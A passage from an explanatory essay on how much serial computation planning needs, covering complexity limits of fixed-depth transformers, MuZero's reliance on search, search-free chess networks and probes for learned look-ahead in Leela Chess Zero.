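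*TC⁰* is smaller still. Its circuits have polynomial size and constant depth, but their gates can take any number of inputs and check whether at least a given number of them are on. Such circuits can add up a long list of numbers, multiply two numbers or sort a list. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC, and every problem in NC is also in P. Most researchers believe that NC contains problems outside TC⁰ and that P contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved either.

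Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC⁰ circuits can simulate transformers of constant depth and polynomial width. Each transformer layer multiplies numbers, sums them across all tokens and applies simple functions. Constant-depth circuits can do this if the numbers have few enough bits, so a circuit that simulates a fixed number of layers also has constant depth. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) starts from this result.

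"Short enough" means that for an input of *n* tokens, each number has at most a constant multiple of log *n* bits. With unlimited precision, a single number could hold a whole memory and the proof would fail. The assumption is realistic for current models. The smallest Gemma 3 has 16-bit activations, and log₂ *n* is 15 for the longest text it accepts.

A fixed-depth transformer therefore can't decide for graphs of every size whether a path connects two places, unless TC⁰ contains more problems than most researchers believe. This is among the simplest planning problems, because it only requires determining whether the destination can be reached.

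### Why does chance make planning serial?

Planning with random outcomes appears to need more depth than finding a path. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that computing an optimal policy is *P-complete*. An ordinary computer can do it in polynomial time, but a highly parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. P would then equal NC, the class of problems that can be solved very fast in parallel. They also showed that planning is in NC when the outcome of every action is certain.

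A world with ten states and two actions shows how uncertain outcomes make planning harder. If outcomes are certain, a 10 × 10 table can hold the best total reward for getting from any state to any other in a given number of steps. Two such tables for successive stretches combine into one of the same size, so the planner can cover long stretches by repeated doubling. But if an action can lead to any of the ten states, the best second action depends on where the first one ends. From one starting state there are 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 two-step policies and more than two million three-step policies. Any of them could be best, depending on the values of the states that follow. No known summary of long stretches stays small in every case, so planners work backwards one decision at a time.

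Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason to expect that a network with limited depth would struggle to plan much in one forward pass. That's plausible for long sequences of small, uncertain steps, but larger steps weaken the argument in two ways.

An option can handle much of the randomness that a planner would otherwise have to consider. Traffic on the way to the airport is unpredictable from second to second, but the driving policy responds to it, and the drive nearly always ends at the airport. The planner still has to average over arrival times, but it can ignore how every other car might move.

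Larger steps also speed up approximate planning when later rewards count for less. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error in the values by at most the discount factor γ. With one-second steps and γ = 0.9999 per second, it takes about 46,000 sweeps to guarantee that the error falls to 1 per cent of its initial size. If every option lasts at least 2,400 seconds, the factor per sweep is at most 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰, or 0.787, and 20 sweeps are enough. Neither figure depends on the number of states. The P-completeness result concerns exact optimality, which may require the planner to distinguish two actions whose values are almost equal.

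### Worlds with short descriptions

The 1987 theorem measures the size of a problem by a list of its states, but few interesting problems are described by listing every state. A world with 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car has fuel or the passport is in the bag, has more than a billion states. So a method that takes time polynomial in the number of states can take time exponential in the length of the description.

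Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, classified many versions of the planning problem by difficulty. Depending on the type of policy and how the world is described, the versions range from ones that are highly parallelizable to ones that may need exponential memory. Some of the hardness results don't depend on unproved assumptions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, proved that finding the best way to route and order jobs in a network of queues takes exponential time in the worst case.

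How the horizon is written can affect how hard planning is. The traveller's 28,800 time steps take 15 binary digits to write down, and each further digit doubles the horizon. Pérez, Shirmohammadi and their co-authors proved that computing an optimal policy for a horizon given in binary is EXPTIME-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time method. Removing chance helps less when the world is described by facts than it did when the states were listed. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists in a deterministic world described by facts is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in P and probably much harder.

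In such worlds, a network has too few serial steps, and the total work can also be too large. A network of practical size can plan well only if the world has regularities it can exploit.

### Storing a model, a policy or a value function

The theorems so far treat the world as part of the input, as if the planner saw it for the first time. A network trained in one world can store what it has learned in its weights, and the depth it needs then depends on what it stores.

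Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, identified a broad class of worlds whose rules fit into circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, while the optimal value function needs exponential size at constant depth. Such a gap arises, for example, when an agent can flip one switch in a row of switches per time step and gets a reward when all of them are on. Predicting the effect of a flip takalmost no depth, and a good policy, which is to flip any switch that's off, also takes almost none. But the value of a state depends on how many switches are off, and constant-depth circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to count them.

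A gap of this kind needn't affect transformers, which can count more easily because the gates of TC⁰ do it in one operation. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning via the Lens of Representation Complexity* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) reports gaps that should hold for neural networks with a constant number of layers, under the usual conjectures. In one class of worlds, a shallow circuit can represent the model, but representing the optimal policy or value function is NP-complete. For example, a state might contain a logical formula whose variables the agent sets one at a time, with a reward if the formula comes out true. The rules are simple, but following an optimal policy would satisfy every formula that can be satisfied.

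In Feng and Zhong's other class, the optimal policy is shallow too, and only the value function is hard. For example, suppose a state contains a circuit, the agent's only useful action is to evaluate the next gate, and the agent gets a reward if the final output is "true". The transition model has to compute only one gate at a time, and the optimal policy always picks the same action. But the value of the initial state depends on whether the whole circuit outputs "true", which is P-complete to compute.

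An agent may therefore need less depth to act well than to predict how well things will turn out. This matters for planning one step ahead with a stored value function *V*, because computing *V* may require most of the depth even though the method looks shallow. A shallow model is easier to store, but the agent has to apply it many times in a row.

### How far does a little more depth go?

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can solve graph connectivity for graphs of every size if it repeats some of its layers so that its depth grows with the logarithm of its input length. This works because each round can double the number of places covered, so 20 rounds cover a million. According to *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), Sanford and colleagues found in 2024 that a logarithmic number of layers is both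 necessary and sufficient.

A transformer with a fixed depth *d* can therefore solve connectivity for inputs up to a length of 2 raised to some multiple of *d*, so adding a few layers multiplies the size of the largest graph it can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal also found that, to match this ability without adding depth, width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length, or a chain of thought would need more than a logarithmic number of tokens. But even with logarithmic depth, a transformer can't solve P-complete problems, such as exact planning with random outcomes, unless NC equals P.

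Checking a long plan can also take few serial steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies machines with a finite number of states that update their state with every symbol they read. If the symbols are actions, running such a machine amounts to predicting where a given plan leads in a small deterministic world. Each action is then a table that gives the next state for each current state. By repeatedly combining these tables in pairs, a network can work out the effect of 1,024 actions in ten rounds.

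For many machines, Liu and colleagues found shortcuts whose depth does not grow with the length of the sequence. For example, to predict the state of a light switch after a thousand flips, it's enough to know whether the number of flips is odd. In their experiments, shallow transformers learned such shortcuts from examples, but the shortcuts often failed on sequences unlike those in training. The shortcuts also only predict the outcome of a given plan. Finding a plan takes a search, or knowledge of which plans tend to work.

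### Clearing a block

In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) ask how large a network must be to solve a given kind of planning problem. They study *relational networks*, which take objects and the relations between them as input, so the same weights work for any number of objects. Transformers belong to this family. Depth is again the number of layers. *Breadth* is the largest number of objects the network can relate in a single internal feature.

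Their main example is Blocks World, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table. Suppose C sits on B, B sits on A, and the goal is to clear A. A planner can work backwards from the goal. To clear A, the hand has to lift B, which requires B to be clear and the hand to be empty. To clear B, the hand has to lift C. The planner should clear B before it makes sure the hand is empty, because lifting C fills the hand again. It then has to empty the hand while keeping B clear, so it can't put C back on B.

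That last reminder is the only condition the planner has to protect while it works on another subgoal, so Mao and colleagues give the problem a *width* of 1. They prove that an ordinary search can solve a problem of width *k* with *N* possible facts in time proportional to *Nᵏ⁺¹*, apart from polynomial factors. A relational network of constant breadth can also solve it, but the network's depth grows with the plan's length *T*.

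The depth can fall much further if a simple rule always picks the right subgoal, because the network then needs only one round per level of subgoals. If every subgoal splits into *b* more, that is about log_b *T* rounds, for the same reason that splitting a route in the middle takes few rounds. Clearing a block doesn't benefit from this. Each block has only one other block directly on top of it, so the subgoals form a single chain whose length equals the height of the stack above A.

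However, the network can find the first block to move in constant depth if it also has information about which blocks are *above* which others, at any height. The first block to move is the one that is above A and has nothing on top of it. Computing "above" from "directly on top of" is itself a connectivity problem, which takes six rounds of doubling for 50 blocks. If the input includes the "above" relation, that serial work has already been done outside the network.

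Mao and colleagues analysed six standard planning problems with a single goal. Blocks World and three transport problems (Logistics, Rover and Elevator) need constant breadth but a depth that grows with the number of objects. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the breadth grows too, because no simple rule gives the order for moving several boxes that block the way. Only Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, needs constant depth. The robot can move directly from any room to any other, so it never has to find a route. The problem's designers had already provided a large step, "go to room X", which makes the plan shallow.

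They then trained small networks on problems with up to ten objects and tested them on problems with up to 50. In one task, the network had to pick three matching parts in order, so before taking the first it had to check that a second fit it and a third fit the second. A one-layer network succeeded in 20 per cent of the ten-object tests and none of the 50-object tests, while a two-layer network always succeeded. In a route-finding task, a three-layer network solved every test with ten cities but only 30 per cent with 30 cities and 23 per cent with 50. A network that repeated its layers more often on larger maps, up to 11 times, solved every test.

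In Blocks World, by contrast, a three-layer network always cleared the block, since dropping blocks onto the table at random works eventually. But with 50 blocks it took 15.7 moves on average, compared with 3.5 for a network whose depth grew with the number of blocks. Too little depth can therefore lead to a wasteful plan instead of a failure, and measuring only success would not reveal the difference.

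### Networks that look one step further per layer

*Action Schema Networks* (Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues, 2017) describes a type of network with a stricter limit than transformers. The network is built directly from the description of a planning problem. Its layers alternate between units for actions and units for facts, and each action is connected only to the facts it depends on or changes. The same weights then work for other problems of the same kind, but information travels only one action further with each pair of layers.

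*ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot at the junction of two one-way corridors, with its goal at the end of one of them. The robot's only decision is which corridor to enter. If the corridor has more places than the network has layers, information about the goal never reaches the units that choose the first move, so no fixed depth is enough for corridors of every length. Each layer extends this network's reach by only a fixed amount, whereas a transformer can double its reach with each round because it can compare any two positions within a layer.

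To compensate, Toyer and colleagues give the network extra inputs from a conventional planning algorithm. The algorithm solves a simplified version of the problem and identifies *landmarks*, which are sets of actions. Every solution must include at least one action from each set. The extra inputs helped in practice, but part of the planning then happens before the forward pass. A designer could also give the robot the option "follow the corridor to its end". The goal would then be one decision away, however long the corridor is.

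### How does a chain of thought add serial steps?

A language model that writes out its reasoning can solve problems that are too deep for one forward pass. To evaluate a circuit, for example, it can write the value of one gate per token. Each pass looks up the values of the two earlier gates it needs and computes the next one. The chain of dependent operations can then be as long as the text, even if each pass is shallow. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with *T* tokens of reasoning, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that circuits with *T* gates can solve.

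Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer with a polynomial number of reasoning tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, while a logarithmic number adds little. Exact planning in a world with random outcomes and an explicit list of states is one of these problems, so a model could in principle do it by writing out the sweeps of value iteration. No transformer can solve the EXPTIME-complete problems with reasoning of polynomial length.

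With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the smallest Gemma 3 could perform up to about 4.5 million operations in series. But the top layer's results can reach the bottom layer of the next pass only through the token between them. The model's vocabulary has 262,144 entries, or 2¹⁸, so a token can carry at most 18 bits. If a calculation has large intermediate results, the model needs many tokens to write them down. A plan with a few large steps has few intermediate results, and the model may be able to finish it before it writes anything.

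### From theorems to trained networks

All these results describe how the required depth grows, but not the constants. A transformer with 26 layers can solve connectivity up to a length of 2 to the power of some multiple of 26. The limit is about 37 if that multiple is 0.2, and about 67 million if it's 1. A four-step plan with three choices per step has a fixed size, so no theorem about growth rules it out for any particular network.

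Most of the hardness results concern the worst case. Road maps and daily routines are far more regular than the worlds theorists construct for their proofs, and a planner that accepts a good plan instead of the best one often needs less serial computation. The limits on fixed-depth transformers also depend on conjectures, though few researchers doubt them.

Where a lower bound does apply, it holds for every setting of the weights, so training cannot overcome it. Positive results are weaker because they show only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that training can find a correct method for connectivity, but only with the right data. It also cites experiments by Saparov and colleagues in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some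 Graphs but Not Others*, success depended on the shape of the graph, although the theory guarantees that a network with enough layers can solve the task on graphs of every shape.

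## How much of MuZero's skill needs search?

Training can store a model, a policy or a value function in a network's weights, but theorems about circuits don't show how good that stored knowledge is in practice. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a good test case because it learns all three and also searches before every move. Researchers can reduce the search or turn it off and measure how much skill is left.

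MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with a simulator that contained the rules of the game. MuZero instead learns what its moves lead to, so it can play Atari video games in addition to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

### How MuZero chooses a move

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the work among three networks. The *representation network* *h* turns recent observations, such as the last eight positions on a Go board, into a *hidden state*, which is a large grid of numbers. The *dynamics network* *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction network* *f* takes a hidden state and gives a policy *p* and a value *v*:

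*s⁰ = h(observations)*

*(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)*

*(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)*

MuZero's hidden state only has to lead to good predictions of rewards, policies and values. It doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen, so it can leave out details that don't affect those predictions.

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over these hidden states. The search consists of *simulations*, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each one starts at the current position and works down the tree, always taking the action with the highest score:

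score(*a*) = *Q(a)* + *c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))*

*Q(a)* is the average value that earlier simulations found after action *a*, *P(a)* is the probability the policy gives *a*, *N(a)* is the number of times the search has tried *a*, and *N* is the total number of tries in that position. The constant *c* is about 1.25. Suppose that after 100 tries, the policy's most probable move has a probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.50 and 80 tries. A second move has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.55 and only four tries. Their scores are 0.59 and 0.80, so the search tries the second move next.

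When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not tried, MuZero calls *g* once to get the new hidden state and *f* once to evaluate it. It then updates the averages along the path back to the start. After the last simulation, it picks its real move based on how often the search tried each move.

### Training the policy on the search

MuZero learns from records of its own games. It encodes a recorded position, applies *g* five times using the actions that followed in the game, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened. The predicted reward should match the real reward and, in board games, the predicted value should match the final result.

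MuZero trains its policy to match the results of its search. If the search used 600 of its 800 simulations on one move, the policy learns to give that move a probability of 75 per cent. This is amortisation, and AlphaZero learned from its searches in the same way. The improved policy then guides later searches towards better moves, and those searches provide better targets.

Search also seems to make learning more effective. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same network on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with Q-learning, a standard method without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

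### How much serial work goes into one move?

In Go, *h* and *g* each have 16 *residual blocks*, which are pairs of layers with a shortcut around them. Playing the move that the policy rates most likely takes one pass through *h* and *f*, or 16 blocks and a few extra layers. A full search adds 800 calls to *g*, or 12,800 more blocks. These calls run one after another because the results of each simulation help determine which moves the next one explores. Search therefore multiplies the number of serial steps per move by about 800.

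A program can reduce the number of serial steps by running several simulations at once, using slightly outdated counts. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) examines 16 positions at a time in its largest searches, but 100,000 simulations still take at least 6,250 rounds.

Most of the computation in MuZero's search goes into choosing which lines of play to examine. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Go on a 9 × 9 board, 400 simulations reach an average depth of about 15 moves, while a depth of 30 takes more than 10,000 simulations. If the 15 moves were already chosen, MuZero could follow them with 15 calls to its dynamics network, *g*.

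Each call to MuZero's learned model covers only one action, such as placing a stone in Go or making one joystick input in Atari, which is held for four frames (a fifteenth of a second). MuZero has no multi-step actions ("options") like "drive to the airport". Its long horizon comes from the value function applied at the end of each simulated line, which in board games estimates who will win, however many moves remain.

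The discount factor in Atari is 0.997 per decision, so a reward 22 seconds away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. In Pong, according to Guei and colleagues, 50 simulations look about 15 decisions ahead on average, which is one second of play. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, that second would contribute about 4 per cent of the total value, and the value function would have to supply the rest.

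The value function learns this long view during training. Its target in Atari is the reward over the next ten decisions plus the search's estimate of what follows, so information about distant rewards spreads backwards over many updates, much as it does in value iteration. Search can't easily make up for a value function that has never learned about a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get past a long series of obstacles before scoring, MuZero scored zero, while human players averaged 4,753 points.

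### What happens with less search?

How much search helps MuZero depends heavily on the game. In Go, MuZero kept improving as Schrittwieser and colleagues raised its thinking time from the 0.1 seconds used in training to ten seconds, and it did as well as AlphaZero with a perfect simulator. MuZero plans in the thick sense when it plays Go, by the test of whether more thinking time improves play while the weights stay frozen.

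MuZero's average performance in Atari rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. They also suspect that MuZero's model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, which would make long searches less useful.

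Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the uses of search. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go, and three tasks in controlling a simulated body. They scored each version on a scale where 0 is an untrained policy and 100 is the full MuZero.

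A version that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and never searched to choose its actions, reached a median score of 46.7. Searching deeper to compute the targets raised this to 68.5. Using search only to choose actions during training, which leads the agent into more informative situations, raised it to 66.7. A version that did both reached 90.3 without searching in the final test. Searching in the test as well added the last ten points.

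The effect of search at test time varied widely between tasks, which the median doesn't show. It was large only in Go and Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. In most of the other tasks, the policy had already learned nearly everything search could contribute.

Hamrick and colleagues also found that searching only two moves ahead during training was enough to learn a reasonably good policy, even for Sokoban and Go. This fits the way MuZero learns, since each two-move search can correct the policy slightly, and over many rounds of training the corrections add up to skill that no single search of that depth could produce.

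Gumbel MuZero, a later version, needs even fewer simulations. With only a few, the original search may never try a good move to which the policy assigns a low probability, and it can recommend something worse than the policy it started from. The Gumbel version draws a few different candidate moves at random, favouring those with higher probability under the policy, and divides its simulations among them. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that Danihelka and co-authors obtained strong results in Go with only two or four simulations in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*. At 16 blocks per simulation, two simulations add only 32 blocks to the chain.

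### What can the learned model do?

If MuZero had learned an accurate model of each game, it could use the model to discover strategies it had never tried. Jinke He and colleagues tested the model's accuracy in two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout. They gave the model sequences of actions and compared the rewards it predicted with the real ones.

MuZero's model made very accurate predictions one or two steps ahead, but its errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for actions that MuZero was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. Such a model can't guide the agent to a better policy, because it doesn't predict that the policy is better.

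He et al. then removed the policy from the search, so all actions started out equally likely. To isolate the model, they also replaced the value function with random play inside the model. Search with the true rules could still find good actions. Search with MuZero's own model worked only partly in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. Restoring the policy helped, partly because it kept the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is more accurate.

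MuZero's model is therefore a poor substitute for a simulator. He et al. suggest that it may matter more as a way to represent values and policies, with each extra step through the dynamics network giving MuZero more computation. Schrittwieser et al. made a similar suggestion about Go, where MuZero slightly outplayed AlphaZero despite using fewer blocks per evaluation. They proposed that each call to *g* might build on earlier calls to analyze the position more deeply. On this view, part of the benefit of search comes from extra serial depth, whether or not the hidden states describe real future positions.

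Guei and colleagues trained another network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures of the game. In 9 × 9 Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the pictures stayed accurate for a few moves and then blurred. They were less accurate in Atari games, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout. MuZero is trained on only five steps at a time, and the Atari predictions got markedly worse beyond that point.

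Search can tolerate some of these errors because it averages many estimates. If the value of a move comes out 0.2 too high in one simulation and 0.2 too low in the next, the errors cancel. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate than single predictions. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that are always in the same direction. Guei and colleagues found such errors in Pong, though they stayed within limits.

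These differences affected how much search was useful. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, probably because errors accumulated. More search can therefore make a planner worse if its model is not accurate enough.

Errors in the value function can do similar damage. Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero the true rules and replaced its usual search with one that tries every action in turn. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations try each action once, and the agent then picks the one with the highest value. This agent did much worse than the policy alone. The value function had learned mainly from situations that the policy leads to, so it made larger errors in unusual ones. One-step planning therefore needs a value function that is accurate for the actions the agent rejects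 as well as those it takes.

### Playing with no search at all

AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero and MuZero, learned Go entirely from games against itself. Its network played far worse when it chose moves without search. MuZero also benefited from longer searches throughout its training in Go, which Schrittwieser and colleagues describe as consistent with the earlier results for AlphaGo Zero.

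*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives more precise figures for chess. They come from a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that works similarly. Each program played in three forms: following its policy, choosing the move with the best value one step ahead, and searching with 400 simulations. The results are Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent.

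| Program | Policy only | Value one step ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. In both programs, looking one step ahead was better than following the policy, unlike in Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban experiment. Looking one step ahead also adds little serial depth, because the network can evaluate all the legal moves at once.

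Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer to play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single computer about 8,864 days. The largest network, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

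This network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, very few of which began from positions in its training data. It had learned to judge positions it had never seen, so memorising games can't explain its strength.

Against other programs on Lichess, however, the network's rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on; the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable; and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In the tournament, the network was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

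Some of the network's weaknesses came from choosing each move independently. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. In winning positions it sometimes made aimless moves, because a forced mate in three moves and one in five both counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning. It could start on one winning plan, switch to another at the next move, and eventually fail to win. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked winning, so the network had some help from search in finishing its games.

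They also varied the number of layers in smaller networks with the same number of parameters. Eight-layer networks solved 79.5 per cent of the puzzles, 16-layer networks solved 81.3 per cent, and 32-layer networks solved 79.5 per cent. Networks with two or four layers did much worse. Some serial depth helps, but these results don't suggest that adding layers alone would close the gap to Stockfish.

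Better designs have since produced stronger play from networks of similar depth. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built a 15-layer network that represents the relations between squares in a way better suited to chess. When it played the move its policy ranked highest, it was rated 2,347, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network on the same scale. It also used about 30 times less computation per move. Most of that saving is in parallel work, because it evaluates the position once instead of evaluating every legal move.

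*Chessformer* (2026) develops this design further, with a 191-million-parameter network for Leela. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another of Leela's 15-layer transformers, using one forward pass per move, won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2,100.

A network can sometimes judge a position more accurately in one pass than a search program does after examining billions of positions. In a game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but set up a *fortress*, an arrangement that the stronger side can't break through. Monroe and Chalmers' network assigned a probability of 92.8 per cent to the only move that held the draw, and put the chance of a draw at 76.3 per cent. Stockfish had searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win, and it continued to do so for more than 100 moves. A search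 that advances one move at a time has trouble showing that no progress is possible, but a network can learn to recognise such positions.

The video game Dota 2 involves a much longer sequence of decisions. Two teams of five fight for control of a map in matches that often last more than half an hour. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in a version of the game with a restricted choice of characters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by OpenAI's Dota team, describes the system and its matches against people.

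OpenAI Five chose its actions without a tree search. Reinforcement learning had trained its policy on the outcomes of whole games, so it could learn to make moves whose benefits came many minutes later. The network was also recurrent, so its chain of computation could grow during the match. Its victories show that an agent can play long games well without explicit search, but they don't show whether it was following long plans or responding well to each situation as it arose.

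### Can training replace search?

The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that a network can become as strong without tree search as with it. He thinks the network provides almost all of the skill, and search mostly corrects occasional blunders by looking a few moves ahead. Because the network can learn to avoid those blunders, he argues, anything that search achieves can be distilled into a network that trains for longer.

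In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained many AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He found that computation during training could substitute for computation during play according to a simple relationship. An agent with more training needs less search to reach the same strength. In the data that *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) takes from Jones's experiments, the search used 64 nodes throughout training, and only its size during play varied.

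This surprised Jones, who had expected computation during play to achieve the same skill with much less computation than training. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that may come up. Training therefore takes a lot of computation, but the agent does it once and uses the result in every later game.

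The chess ratings partly support Gwern. Leela's network reached 2,418 when looking only one step ahead, 52 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network made up for nearly all of that search. But Leela gained 440 points when it also used 400 simulations, so its training had not made search redundant.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports a much larger gap for a network trained with limited computing power. The network was rated 1,658 when it followed its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. Returns diminished, with the last tenfold increase in search adding only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate this one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 simulations. The original was about 240 points stronger with only 10,000 simulations, so a better network can improve play more than a tenfold increase in search.

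Jones's result therefore supports a narrower claim than Gwern's. Over the range he studied, training could replace a given amount of search, but that doesn't mean a network without search can match the same network with search. Hex has very simple rules, and Jones wanted to see whether the pattern holds in other games. The evidence from Go is less favourable to Gwern's claim, because search still helped MuZero at the end of training.

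Part of the remaining gap may come from how these networks learn rather than from their limited depth. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that copying a search is a slightly different task from playing well without one. A search may choose a risky sacrifice because it has calculated the moves that follow. A network that copies the sacrifice may miss the follow-up and lose, when a quieter move would have suited it better. The network also learns from positions that arise when both players search, but its own weaker play leads to different positions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* proposes to continue training the network on games it plays without search, rewarding it according to the results.

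Another approach is to train the network to predict how the game will continue, beyond its next move. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess network trained this way. In small-scale tests it was 653 rating points stronger than a network trained only on the next move, and 542 points stronger than one that used 100 simulations of tree search. The tree search relied on a weak value function, so the comparison is weak evidence about Leela or Stockfish. The network also refines its prediction over several passes, which gives it more serial steps than a single pass allows. A single pass remains at a disadvantage where the right move depends on a long forced sequence, such as a *ladder* in Go, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board.

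## Do networks without built-in search plan internally?

To find out whether a chess network without built-in search computes the consequences of its moves, researchers examine its *activations*, the numbers its units pass from one layer to the next.

### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum *p · h* of the activations *h*. Researchers record *h* in thousands of situations and adjust the weights *p* until the sum is high when the fact is true and low when it is false. The fact can be about the future, such as "the next push on this box will be to the left". If the probe is also accurate in new situations, the activations contain information about that push.

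A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't plan. The probe may compute the answer itself, so researchers also train probes on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, and compare the results. A harder problem is that the network may contain the information without using it, in which case changing that information would not change the network's output.

An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations partway through the forward pass, let the later layers run as usual, and check whether the output changes as the supposed plan implies. They can set activations to zero (*ablation*), copy them from a run on a different input (*activation patching*) or push them in a chosen direction (*steering*). For example, the smallest change that raises a probe's weighted sum to a value α is

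*h′* = *h* + *(α − p · h) · p / |p|²*

Interventions need comparisons too, because a large change almost anywhere can disrupt a network. If the network has a plan, intervening in the relevant place should have a much larger effect than intervening elsewhere.

### Looking ahead in chess

The network in Leela Chess Zero normally guides a tree search, but it also plays well without one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own activations in each layer. Researchers can therefore look for signs of a future move in the activations of the square where the piece will land.

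Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning line of play. They removed the puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, because simple patterns might be enough for those. They also removed the ones Leela got wrong, because they wouldn't know which future moves to look for. This left about 22,500. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives mate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the mate is the third move.

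Given the square where the first move lands, their probe predicted with 92 per cent accuracy where the third move would land. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights.

To test whether Leela used this information, the researchers made a second version of each puzzle by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but had little effect on the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered version. In layer 10, doing this to the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Doing it to the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced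 the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 37 per cent.

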